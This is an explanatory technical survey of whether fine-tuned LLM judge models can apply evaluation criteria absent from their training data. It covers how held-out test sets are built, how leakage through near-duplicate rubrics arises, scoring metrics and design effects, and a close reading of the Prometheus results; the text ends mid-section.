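# Whether fine-tuned judge models generalise to evaluation criteria they were never trained on

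## Judge models, criteria and how a judge is scored

A judge model is a language model fine-tuned to grade or compare the text that other language models produce. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, known as the base model, on examples of one task. A judge applies a criterion, which is a quality stated in words, such as factual accuracy, brevity, or a tone formal enough for a manager. A training set covers a limited number of criteria, but users can always write new ones, so it matters whether a judge can apply criteria that its training data never contained. Researchers disagree about whether judges can do this.

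The usual alternative to a fine-tuned judge is to prompt a large general model through its maker's paid service. This works fairly well. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites early work in which strong general models agreed with human preferences on ordinary chat more than 80% of the time. The main objections are cost and confidentiality. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early judge that takes user-written rubrics, put the price of one moderately large evaluation with GPT-4 at over $2,000. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives the cost as N × (αB_in + βB), where N is the number of responses, B_in the length of the prompt, B the length of the output, and α and β the prices per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The prompt includes the description of the criterion, so the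 user pays for that description again with every response. The user must also send the text being evaluated outside their own network, which may rule out this method for confidential material.

Providers also retire hosted models, whereas a judge whose weights are stored on the user's own disk stays the same until the user changes it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records a notice of 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the drawbacks of its retirements. A user's post in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* dates OpenAI's shutdown of gpt-4-1106-preview to 26 March 2026. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared four fine-tuned judges with that version of GPT-4. Nobody can now repeat the comparison exactly through OpenAI's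 standard programming interface, which doesn't accept requests for models that OpenAI has shut down.

These are reasons for people to run a small model themselves, but not yet reasons to train one. In 2023 the case for training was that Kim and colleagues found even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, inadequate for grading by custom rubrics. Small models have improved since. Laddha and colleagues found that Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters and no training as a judge, gave the right verdict 89.55% of the time on whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The same model came only ninth among their judges at scoring conversations, so skill at checking answers against a key does not guarantee skill at looser kinds of grading. Still, the untuned base model is now good enough that a fine-tuned judge has to beat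 it to justify the training.

People want to write their own criteria partly because a single overall score can obscure a response's specific strengths and weaknesses, especially if the response is long or high-stakes (*RubricRAG*, 2026). What counts as good also depends on the use. Kim and colleagues give the examples of readability for a child, playfulness and cultural sensitivity. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a written rubric as the specification of a measurement, so changing the rubric should change what the same judge measures.

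### One judging call

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a message telling their manager that the sales report will be a day late. The assistant writes "report's gonna be a day late, soz". The user then asks a judge to grade the response.

For this, Kim and colleagues use a prompt with a fixed layout. They first describe the task and tell the judge to assess the response "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". They then give the instruction, the response, a reference answer that would earn the top score, and the rubric, which consists of the criterion and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. The judge writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score. Here is the sales-report message under two criteria, with only the lowest and highest score descriptions.

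| Part of the call | Formality | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Is the tone formal enough for a manager? | Does the message give the news without wasted words? |
| Score 1 | Slang or chatty wording throughout | Padding makes up most of the message |
| Score 5 | Polite, complete, professional sentences | The news, in about as few words as it needs |
| Reference answer (optional) | "I am sorry to let you know that the sales report will reach you a day late." | "The sales report will be a day late." |
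| Feedback | "Gonna" and "soz" are slang, and the message has no proper sentence. | Seven words state what is late and by how much. |
| Score | 1 | 5 |

Both scores are right. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *X-EVAL*, an evaluator for dialogue, summaries and text generated from data, give a compact way of writing the task:

c = f(x, S, a)

Here x is the text to grade, S is any other text the judge needs (the instruction, a source document, the conversation so far), a is the criterion, and c is the resulting assessment. Apart from the reference answers, x and S are identical in the two columns of the table. Only a differs, yet c moves from one end of the scale to the other. A judge that ignored a and scored the general quality of the message would give the same score in both columns, so at least one score would be wrong. The question about unseen criteria is whether f still gives good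 assessments for an a that was absent from training.

Kim and colleagues include a reference answer so that the judge doesn't have to work out a good answer before grading. The reference answer also gives the judge some information about the criterion, because one that deserves top marks for brevity is itself brief.

Some judges give a score without writing feedback. Liu and colleagues turn the criterion into a yes-or-no question. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The model in *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) generates no text. It converts the input and each level description into a list of numbers, measures how closely the input matches each level, and converts these matches into a probability for each level. Because it can store and reuse a rubric's numbers, a judgment takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric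 is. An ordinary prompted judge with 8 billion parameters slowed from 32 to 516 milliseconds as each of five level descriptions grew from 10 to 3,000 tokens.

The example above is pointwise grading, in which the judge scores a single response. In pairwise selection, the judge sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one. Pairwise judges often suffer from position bias: the verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Some tests therefore count a verdict as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. A pointwise judge avoids this problem because it sees one response at a time. A user can still get a pairwise verdict from it by grading each response separately and comparing the scores, although ties are common on a five-point scale.

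### Two ways to train a judge

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions, responses and evaluations of those responses. People or a stronger model provide the evaluations. The developers put each example into a prompt template like the one above, then adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to produce the recorded evaluation, including the feedback. Because the model learns by imitation, it needs many good evaluations, which *CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes as potentially costly.

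Reinforcement learning needs only the correct verdict. The model generates its own reasoning and a verdict c, and a program gives a reward of 1 if c matches the label c* and 0 otherwise. In the most common family of algorithms, the model makes several attempts at the same item, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach to training judges.

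A judge that generates its own criteria may never see a user-written one in training. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, one good and one deliberately worse. For mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For everyday requests, a model produced the worse response by garbling the instruction and answering the garbled version. The judge received the original instruction and both responses, and learned to generate its own criteria before giving a verdict. Hong and colleagues point out that a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict doesn't show whether the judge chose the wrong criterion or applied the right one carelessly. When the user supplies the criterion, the judge only has to apply it.

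### How researchers score a judge

Researchers test a judge by running it on responses that already have labels and measuring how well its output matches those labels. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts or scores that equal the label. For five-point scales, some studies also report the share of scores within one point of the label.

Raw accuracy flatters a judge, because guessing earns marks too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

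κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa corrects the observed rate of agreement, P_o, for the rate expected by chance, P_e. With two equally common verdicts, P_e is 0.5, so an accuracy of 75% becomes a kappa of 0.5. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that this correction lowered the scores of the judges it tested by an average of 10.2 points on RewardBench and 23.7 points on JudgeBench, two public collections of response pairs.

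Studies of pointwise judges more often report correlation. Pearson's r measures how close the judge's scores j and the labels h come to lying on a straight line:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(j − j̄)²)

The bars mark averages. Spearman's ρ replaces each score with its rank, so it depends only on whether the judge puts the responses in the right order. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation of the kind that coefficient measures.

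A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human scores and still have zero accuracy. If people give four responses the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsh judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Pearson and Spearman are both 1 but no score matches. If the judge corrects its last score to 5, accuracy rises to 25%, Spearman stays at 1, and Pearson falls to 0.98. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), 36 of the 54 models tested as judges had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test of actual agreement. Judges can also come close to human labels but rank answers poorly. On a set of legal answers graded by counting errors, RubriX came within one level of the lawyers' label 96.4% of the time. Yet across that benchmark as a whole, none of the judges Paramasivam and Rajkumar tested had an average rank correlation above 0.068 when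 ordering answers to the same task.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that measured the correlation between judges and medical experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

When a test covers many criteria, as tests of unseen criteria usually do, pooling the scores can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose experts and the judge both score most responses low on originality and high on spelling. The pooled correlation will look respectable even if the judge cannot tell a good response from a bad one within each criterion. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, warns of this effect.

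All these measures depend on where the labels come from. Of the four judges that Huang and colleagues examined, two were trained and tested on labels from GPT-4. A high score on such a test means that the judge agrees with GPT-4, including where GPT-4 is wrong. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write a response that would deserve a given score, from 1 to 5, and used that intended score as the label without having GPT-4 grade the response. When GPT-4 later graded responses made this way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74, so intended scores and graded scores are not interchangeable.

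Human labels are the better standard for most purposes, but they are less reliable than they look, because a study's human score is usually the average or median of ratings from several people who disagreed. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined the individual ratings behind three studies of judges for software engineering. In one, six people rated how well programmers' notes captured the changes they had made to their code, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the notes. In another, nine students rated the readability of code, and their agreement was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters on which 1 is full agreement. Han and colleagues' annotators, who had the more clear-cut task of checking answers against a reference, reached 0.79 on the same measure.

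A middling score may therefore be close to the best possible on a vague criterion but poor on a precise one. He et al. address this by holding out one rater at a time, scoring that rater against the median of the others, and comparing the judge with the result. By this measure, the best judge from each of the three original studies fell short of the human baseline overall. Few of the studies that test judges on unseen criteria report such a baseline, so their absolute scores are hard to interpret and comparisons with the base model are more useful.

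There are two main views on whether a fine-tuned judge works on a criterion it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues hold that a judge trained on enough different criteria learns to apply written standards in general, including new ones. Huang and colleagues hold that fine-tuning turns the model into a classifier for its training task, so changing the criterion in the prompt does little to change the score.

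## What makes a criterion unseen, and how test sets are built to check

To choose between these views, researchers need to test a judge on criteria it has not already learned. But test data can differ from training data in several ways besides having new criteria, and studies use "unseen" and "held-out" for most of them. A judge can therefore do well on held-out data without being tested on any new criteria.

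### What a test can hold out

Suppose a judge's training data include the sales-report message, graded for formality. The table lists seven things a test could then change, roughly in order of difficulty. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| The response | A different answer to the same request, graded for formality |
| The question | An answer to a request for a message declining a meeting, graded for formality |
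| The wording of the criterion | The same, but the criterion reads "Would this register suit a message to one's boss?" |
| The criterion | Brevity, from the same collection of rubrics as formality |
| The dataset | Brevity, with the rubric, requests, answers and scores all from another research group |
| The task type | Brevity of news summaries, after training on chat answers only |
| The output format | Picking the briefer of two summaries, after training on 1-to-5 scores only |

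The order is a rule of thumb. Switching from scores to pairwise choices may well hurt a judge's performance less than a new criterion does. Studies also often make one of the later changes without the earlier ones.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained pairwise judges to pick the correct one of two answers to mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. They tested the two easiest changes separately, with one test set of new answers to training questions and another in which the questions were new as well. They also varied which models wrote the answers, because a judge trained on older models' answers will later have to grade those of newer models. All these tests used the same criterion as training, correctness, so none of them measures generalisation to unseen criteria.

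The usual way to make a test set is to set aside a random share of the data, but for judges this often makes only the responses new. The Feedback Collection, which Kim and colleagues made to train their judge, has 1,000 rubrics, 20 instructions per rubric and five responses per instruction, or 100,000 examples. If a researcher sets aside a random 10% of the examples, a test example's instruction is new to the judge only if its other four responses are also in the test set. The chance of that is about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Setting aside a random 10% of the instructions instead makes the test instructions new, but a test instruction's rubric is new only if the rubric's other 19 instructions are also in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.1¹⁹. To hold out a criterion, the researcher has to put all 100 examples for each rubric in either the training set or the test set.

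Splitting one collection in this way produces a same-source test, in which the criteria are new but come from the same procedure or dataset as the training criteria. A new-source test takes its criteria, questions and labels from a dataset the judge was not trained on. This is usually harder, but its criteria may not be new. Many datasets ask people to rate helpfulness or coherence, and a judge may have already learned either one from its training data.

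### How four studies drew the line

Kim and colleagues tested their judge on Feedback Bench, which has two parts of 1,000 instructions each. One part reuses the 1,000 training rubrics, with one instruction per rubric. The other uses 50 new rubrics, with an average of 20 instructions per rubric. It is unclear whether a person or a machine wrote the new rubrics. Kim and colleagues list them as hand-crafted in their table of test sets, in contrast to the machine-generated training rubrics, but write in the text that they generated them the same way as the training set. In their appendix on the benchmark, they compare the wording of the training and test rubrics without identifying who wrote the new ones. The second account seems more likely, because they also describe the whole benchmark as a product of the procedure used to make the training set. On either account, GPT-4 wrote the responses,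 as it did for training, so this is a same-source test.

Liu and colleagues built AspectInstruct, the dataset behind X-Eval, from existing collections of human ratings. They used 14 aspects (their word for criteria) for training and 13 for testing, and no dataset supplies both training and test items. The test also includes one task type that is absent from training, turning structured data about hotels and restaurants into sentences. They count an aspect as new if it has a familiar name but belongs to a different task, so naturalness, which is a training aspect for dialogue, counts as unseen for text generated from data. Naturalness is the only name on both sides of the split. Understandability and informativeness each count twice among the unseen aspects, so the 13 include only ten names that the training data lack.

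In *Foundational Autoraters* (2024), Vu, Krishna and colleagues at Google trained a family of judges called FLAMe on 102 tasks with 5.3 million human judgments, and tested it on 53 tasks from 12 benchmarks. They treat tasks from different datasets as distinct even if the definitions and criteria are similar, so their split holds out datasets more reliably than criteria. For example, one test benchmark asks whether a document supports a claim, and the training data include about a dozen datasets on factual accuracy and support from a source. They deliberately trained on one of the 12 benchmarks, HelpSteer, and tested on its validation set. With another dataset, they trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries and tested on the scores for single summaries, which changes the output format but not the dataset.

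Paramasivam and Rajkumar split their data by criterion. None of the criteria or level descriptions in RubriX's test set of 6,749 judgments appear in its training data, although both sets come from the same sources. This rule strictly excludes repeated text, but a test criterion may still have the same meaning as one in the training data. For example, they held out the complexity criterion of HelpSteer and the verbosity criterion of its successor, HelpSteer2. The two datasets rate the same five qualities, and the other eight criteria stayed in the training data. The judge therefore probably learned about complexity from HelpSteer2 and about verbosity from HelpSteer.

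### Near-duplicate criteria

The risk of leakage is greatest when researchers use a model to expand a small set of rubrics into a large one. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics, showed GPT-4 four of them at random and asked for a new one, then asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the result. They repeated this process for ten rounds until they had 1,000 rubrics. The paraphrasing prompt asks for sentences that keep the original meaning but vary in word choice, structure and formality. Kim and colleagues wanted the judge to cope with familiar rubrics in unfamiliar words, which is sensible for training but causes problems for testing. If one version of a rubric is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test rubric is new only in its wording. The 1,000 rubrics may also contain far fewer than 1,000 different criteria.

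In their appendix, Kim and colleagues measure overlap using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They compare random training rubrics with random test rubrics, find little overlap, and conclude that the test rubrics are unseen. One weakness of this check is that random pairs can easily miss copies. If each of the 50 test rubrics had one exact copy among the 1,000 training rubrics, only 50 of the 50,000 possible pairs would be copies, and a plot of random pairs would look almost the same as if there were none. It would be better to compare each test rubric with the training rubric closest to it.

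The other weakness is that ROUGE-L measures shared words, and paraphrases may share very few. Take three criteria:

- "Is the tone formal enough for a manager?"
- "Would this register suit a message to one's boss?"
- "Is the tone cheerful enough for a toddler?"

The manager and boss criteria require nearly the same thing, but the only word they share is "a", and their ROUGE-L score is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The manager and toddler criteria require very different things but score 0.75. A filter based on wording would therefore remove the manager and toddler pair and keep the manager and boss pair, which is a near-duplicate.

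Near-duplicates of seen criteria can also end up in the unseen set when people write the definitions. In AspectInstruct, engagingness is a seen aspect of dialogue and interestingness an unseen one. Liu and colleagues define engagingness as the degree to which a response encourages further interaction, holds interest and stimulates an exchange of ideas or emotions. They define interestingness as the degree to which a response stimulates engagement, thought or emotion and creates a desire to continue the conversation. The sentence they use to express a good engagingness score even describes the response as interesting. A judge trained to grade engagingness has therefore already learned most of what it needs to grade interestingness.

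Work on other kinds of benchmark suggests that duplicates can inflate a score and are hard to filter out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of programming problems, which are training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. They then ran the filters that developers commonly use to keep test items out of training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

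Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It rose just as much on the other half, although they had added no versions of those puzzles to the training data. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that training on some items of a benchmark improves results on its other items but not on related benchmarks. The evidence that the gain didn't carry over to related benchmarks is weak, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles both before and after training. In programming, however, training on duplicates of one benchmark raised the score on another from 55% to 67%.

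Same-source tests of judges are open to the same doubt, although Spiesberger and colleagues did not study judges. Even if a test set contains no duplicate criteria, a judge may learn habits specific to the collection, such as how GPT-4 writes when asked for a response that deserves a 2. These habits would help with every rubric in the collection, including those the judge never trained on, but not with rubrics from elsewhere. Removing duplicates wouldn't solve this, so new-source tests are also necessary.

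### Checking by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues found their duplicates in two stages. They first used a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and compared embeddings to find the training items closest to each test item. A language model then labelled each pair as a duplicate or not.

The labelling stage matters because a high similarity score doesn't prove that two items are duplicates. Between 15% and 40% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, were not. Checking only the closest match would also miss many duplicates. Only 28% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces had a duplicate as their closest match, but 76% had one among the 100 closest in each training dataset. The labels seem fairly reliable. On a sample that Spiesberger and colleagues labelled by hand, the model recognised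 at least 96% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It did worse when one item covered only part of the other, missing 30% of such pairs for CodeForces.

The same method would take less computation for rubrics, because 50 test rubrics and 1,000 training rubrics make 50,000 pairs of short texts, few enough for a model to label all of them without the embedding stage. Deciding what to ask the model is harder. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The equivalent question for criteria is whether a grader who can apply the training criterion can already apply the test criterion. Asking this would also identify training criteria that are broader than the test criterion, such as professional tone, which largely covers formality.

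Liu and colleagues compared the embeddings of their aspect definitions to find which other aspect was most similar to each one, so that the judge could grade that similar aspect first and use the result as a clue. They did this to improve the judge's scores, but they could also have used the comparison to audit the split.

Whether a criterion counts as unseen will sometimes be a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues note that human scores for naturalness and engagingness in dialogue tend to rise and fall together, although the definitions differ, so correlated scores do not make two criteria the same. Researchers can handle doubtful cases by reporting results separately for test criteria that closely resemble a training criterion and for those that do not. If the judge does well only on the first group, it has probably learned to recognise paraphrases of its training criteria.

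### The criterion gap and the gain over the base model

Once a test has seen and unseen criteria, there are two common ways to decide whether a judge passes. Let T stand for the fine-tuned judge's score on some measure, such as accuracy or correlation, and B for the base model's score on the same items:

criterion gap = T_unseen − T_seen

gain over the base model = T_unseen − B_unseen

The criterion gap compares one judge on two sets of criteria, and the gain compares two models on one set. Here is an example with invented correlations:

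| | Seen criteria | Unseen criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The criterion gap is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, and the gain over the base model is 0.60 − 0.48 = +0.12. A researcher who expects a judge to grade new criteria as well as old ones would conclude that this judge fails to generalise, but a user choosing between the two models for a new criterion would do better with the fine-tuned one. Some of the disagreement about judges comes from this difference in standards, and studies don't always make clear which one they apply.

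Scoring the base model on the seen criteria as well gives an estimate of how much harder the unseen criteria are. The base model had no judge training on either set, and its score is 0.02 lower on the unseen criteria. The remaining 0.18 of the fine-tuned judge's gap would then come from training. Training added 0.30 on seen criteria and 0.12 on unseen ones, so 40% of the improvement carried over.

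Either measure can mislead if a study reports it alone. In this example, a judge that learned nothing from training would have a criterion gap of only −0.02, which looks excellent. A judge can also have a large gap because training worked very well on the seen criteria. The gap is hard to interpret unless the items for the seen criteria have new questions and responses. Otherwise it mixes the effect of a new criterion with the effect of new questions. Singh and colleagues measure the effect of new questions separately, by subtracting a judge's accuracy on seen questions from its accuracy on unseen ones. Feedback Bench avoids mixing the two effects because both of its parts have new instructions.

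The gain has a different weakness, because a base model can perform poorly for reasons unrelated to how well it grades. Kim and colleagues found it extremely difficult to get their base model, Llama-2-Chat, to give its score in the format they asked for, and had to accept variants such as "Score: 4 out of 5". Part of the gain over such a model may come from learning the output format. Paramasivam and Rajkumar avoided this problem with their untuned comparison model by assigning a letter to each rubric level and reading the probability the model gave each letter. Newer base models follow formatting instructions more reliably, so this problem matters most for the early results.

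### Why the number of criteria matters more than the number of items

Feedback Bench's 1,000 items cover only 50 unseen rubrics, and items that share a rubric are not independent. If a judge mistakes brevity for incompleteness, it will probably get most of the 20 brevity items wrong, and the later errors will add little information to the first few. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests whose prompts come from a limited number of templates and paraphrase families.

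Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per rubric, and ρ is the correlation between items with the same rubric. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between groups, here rubrics. ρ is 0 if the rubric makes no difference to how well the judge does, and 1 if the judge does equally well on every item with the same rubric. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

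If ρ is 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, 20 items per rubric give a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 1,000 items then carry as much information as about 345 independent ones, and margins of error grow by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7. For a judge with 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if the items are treated as independent.

The next table shows what happens if the researcher adds items or spreads them over more rubrics, with ρ still at 0.1.

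| Rubrics | Items per rubric | Total items | Design effect | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 4.9 | 408 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 20.9 | 478 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 909 |

Spreading the original 1,000 items over 100 rubrics adds more information than using ten times as many items on the same 50 rubrics. As the number of items per rubric grows, the equivalent number of independent items approaches the number of rubrics divided by ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is 500 independent items for 50 rubrics, and it would be 130 for the 13 unseen aspects in AspectInstruct.

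RubriX's test set is larger, but 4,999 of its 6,749 judgments come from the Feedback Collection, which has 100 responses per rubric. Paramasivam and Rajkumar used 898 of the collection's roughly 1,000 rubrics for training, so the 4,999 judgments must cover between 50 and about 100 rubrics. If judgments that share a rubric have a correlation of 0.1, the 4,999 would carry about as much information as 460 to 850 independent items.

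These figures are approximate. The formula applies to averages such as accuracy and assumes that every rubric has the same number of items. For a correlation coefficient, a researcher can instead draw whole rubrics at random, with replacement, many times and see how much the coefficient varies. The gain over the base model is somewhat less noisy than either model's score, because a rubric that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. But the gain also needs a correction, because fine-tuning may help a lot on some rubrics and do harm on others.

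For accuracy, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate ρ, the correlation within groups, from the data. With only a few groups, this method understates the uncertainty. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Feedback Bench just reaches the minimum with its 50 unseen rubrics, but AspectInstruct has only 13 unseen aspects.

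## The case that judges trained on many criteria can apply new ones

Kim and colleagues' view draws on an analogy with instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks, each described in words. Instruction-tuned models can often perform tasks that were not in their training data. If a criterion is a kind of instruction, a judge trained on enough criteria should learn to grade by whatever criterion appears in the prompt.

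The idea that a judge trained on many criteria can apply new ones is older than language-model judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discussed giving ordinary-language instructions to a reward model, which is a model that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. It suggested that if the training data covered the possible descriptions densely enough, inputs unlike anything in the data might become very rare. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explicitly compare this ability to instruction following and propose reward models that accept any written principle without retraining.

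### Why more criteria should help

If every training example has the same criterion a in c = f(x, S, a), the judge can fit the data perfectly while ignoring a, so it may not learn to use the criterion. If the data also include cases like the sales-report message, which scores 1 for formality and 5 for brevity, the judge has to use a to fit them.

A judge trained on only two criteria could learn a separate grading routine for each and use the criterion's description to choose between them, which would not help with a new criterion. With a thousand criteria, learning a separate routine for each is much harder than learning one general routine that works out from the description what to look for. The general routine would also work on new descriptions. The base model already has some grasp of what words like "formal" and "brief" mean, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to turn that knowledge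 into scores.

If this argument is right, a fine-tuned judge should beat its base model on unseen criteria, and its lead should grow with the number of training criteria. Instruction tuning shows a similar pattern for tasks. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) held out three groups of tasks and trained on one to seven other groups. Average performance on the held-out groups rose with every added group but one, and showed no sign of levelling off. The study also excluded two groups from training because they were too similar to the held-out tasks. The judge studies described so far did not exclude similar criteria in this way.

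*The Flan Collection* (2023) extended the experiment to 1,836 tasks. Performance on a held-out set of exam questions rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same amount. Performance on tasks that were always in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly. *OPT-IML* (2022) also found that adding tasks improved results on new tasks but did not change results on tasks fully included in training. Training on more tasks therefore seems to help mainly with new tasks, with diminishing returns. If criteria behaved like tasks, going from 12 to 1,000 criteria would be a little over six doublings, and getting the same improvement again would take about 83,000 criteria.

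The analogy with instruction tuning is imperfect because a judge can more easily perform well without following the criterion closely. Instruction-tuning tasks range from translation to arithmetic, and a model that ignores the instruction will usually fail. Judge training often uses a single prompt template and scale, and a response that is good by one criterion is often good by others.

### A thousand rubrics from one source

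Kim and colleagues designed the Feedback Collection to prevent some of these shortcuts. For each of the 1,000 rubrics, they had GPT-4 write requests to which the rubric was central, each with a reference answer. GPT-4 then wrote five responses to each request, one for each score, with feedback justifying the score. The prompt required every response to have as many sentences as the reference answer, so that length would not reveal the score, and prohibited using the rubric's keywords in the response. Each score has 20,000 responses, so favouring one score does not help a judge.

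The judge can still learn to grade general quality instead of applying the rubric if responses written to deserve a 1 tend to be poor in general. Each response appears with only one rubric, so the judge never sees the same message get a 1 for formality and a 5 for brevity. A smaller version that Kim and colleagues trained without rubrics still had a correlation of 0.745 on the unseen rubrics, compared with 0.847 for the one trained with rubrics.

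Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, to write the feedback and then the score, and called the resulting judge Prometheus. The table gives Pearson correlations for the 13-billion-parameter version and several comparison models.

| Model | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama-2-Chat 13B) | 0.441 | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
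| Same base, trained on 12 rubrics | 0.482 | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B, untuned | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

The labels on Feedback Bench are GPT-4's intended scores. On the other three benchmarks, the labels are scores GPT-4-0613 gave as a grader, so the last three figures in its row measure its agreement with its own grading.

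The Feedback Bench results support this view about as strongly as they could. The criterion gap is −0.001. Training added 0.420 on seen rubrics and 0.410 on unseen ones, so about 98% of the improvement carried over. (Kim and colleagues give the unseen gain as 0.397, but they subtracted the score of the smaller base model, which has 7 billion parameters.) The 7-billion-parameter judge gained 0.375 on seen rubrics and 0.384 on unseen ones. These gains are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 unseen rubrics.

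Prometheus agrees with the intended scores better than GPT-4 does, although GPT-4 wrote the responses. Kim and colleagues consider this natural, since they trained Prometheus on exactly this kind of data. But it suggests that, besides learning how to apply a rubric, Prometheus learned something about how GPT-4 writes responses meant to earn a particular score, which would not help it elsewhere.

The judge also relies heavily on the reference answer. Without one, the 7-billion-parameter version's correlation on unseen rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626. That is still above the base model's 0.463, but a user with a new criterion would need to supply a reference answer for every question to get the full benefit.

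### Does the number of rubrics matter?

Comparing Prometheus with the model trained on 12 rubrics is the most direct test of whether training on a wider range of rubrics helps. The 12 rubrics come from FLASK, an earlier evaluation dataset, and cover broad qualities such as factuality, readability and conciseness. On the unseen rubrics of Feedback Bench, the model trained on them gained only 0.004 over the base model, while Prometheus gained 0.410. Kim and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to be trained on a wide range of rubrics to handle custom ones.

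However, the two training sets differ in more than the number of rubrics. The 12-rubric model was trained on 30,000 examples and Prometheus on 100,000. The 12-rubric model's examples used responses from 15 different language models, whereas GPT-4 wrote all of the responses for Prometheus. Most importantly, Feedback Bench was made by the same procedure as the Prometheus training data, while the 12-rubric model had not seen data from that source. The comparison on Feedback Bench therefore can't separate the effect of training on more rubrics from the effect of training on data from the same source as the test.

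Vicuna Bench and MT Bench make for a fairer comparison, because neither model trained on them. Each has 80 questions, answered by several chat models, and Kim and colleagues wrote a rubric for each question. On MT Bench the 12-rubric model gained 0.437 over the base model and Prometheus gained 0.493, so 12 rubrics were enough for almost 90% of the improvement. On Vicuna Bench the gains were 0.096 and 0.255. Prometheus, with its 1,000 rubrics, therefore led by 0.056 on MT Bench and 0.159 on Vicuna Bench, compared with 0.406 on Feedback Bench. With 80 items, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0.28 to 0.63, so neither benchmark is large enough to show whether training on more rubrics helped.

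The 12-rubric model beat Prometheus by 0.050 on FLASK Eval, which uses the same 12 rubrics that model was trained on. Kim and colleagues accept that training directly on the target data may be the best option for anyone who needs a judge for one fixed task.

### New questions and real responses

Prometheus's correlation falls from 0.86 on Feedback Bench to about 0.47 on each of the other three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions differ. The Feedback Collection contains long, detailed questions, such as a city planner's request for a new approach to congestion and air pollution, while the other benchmarks contain short ones, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics.

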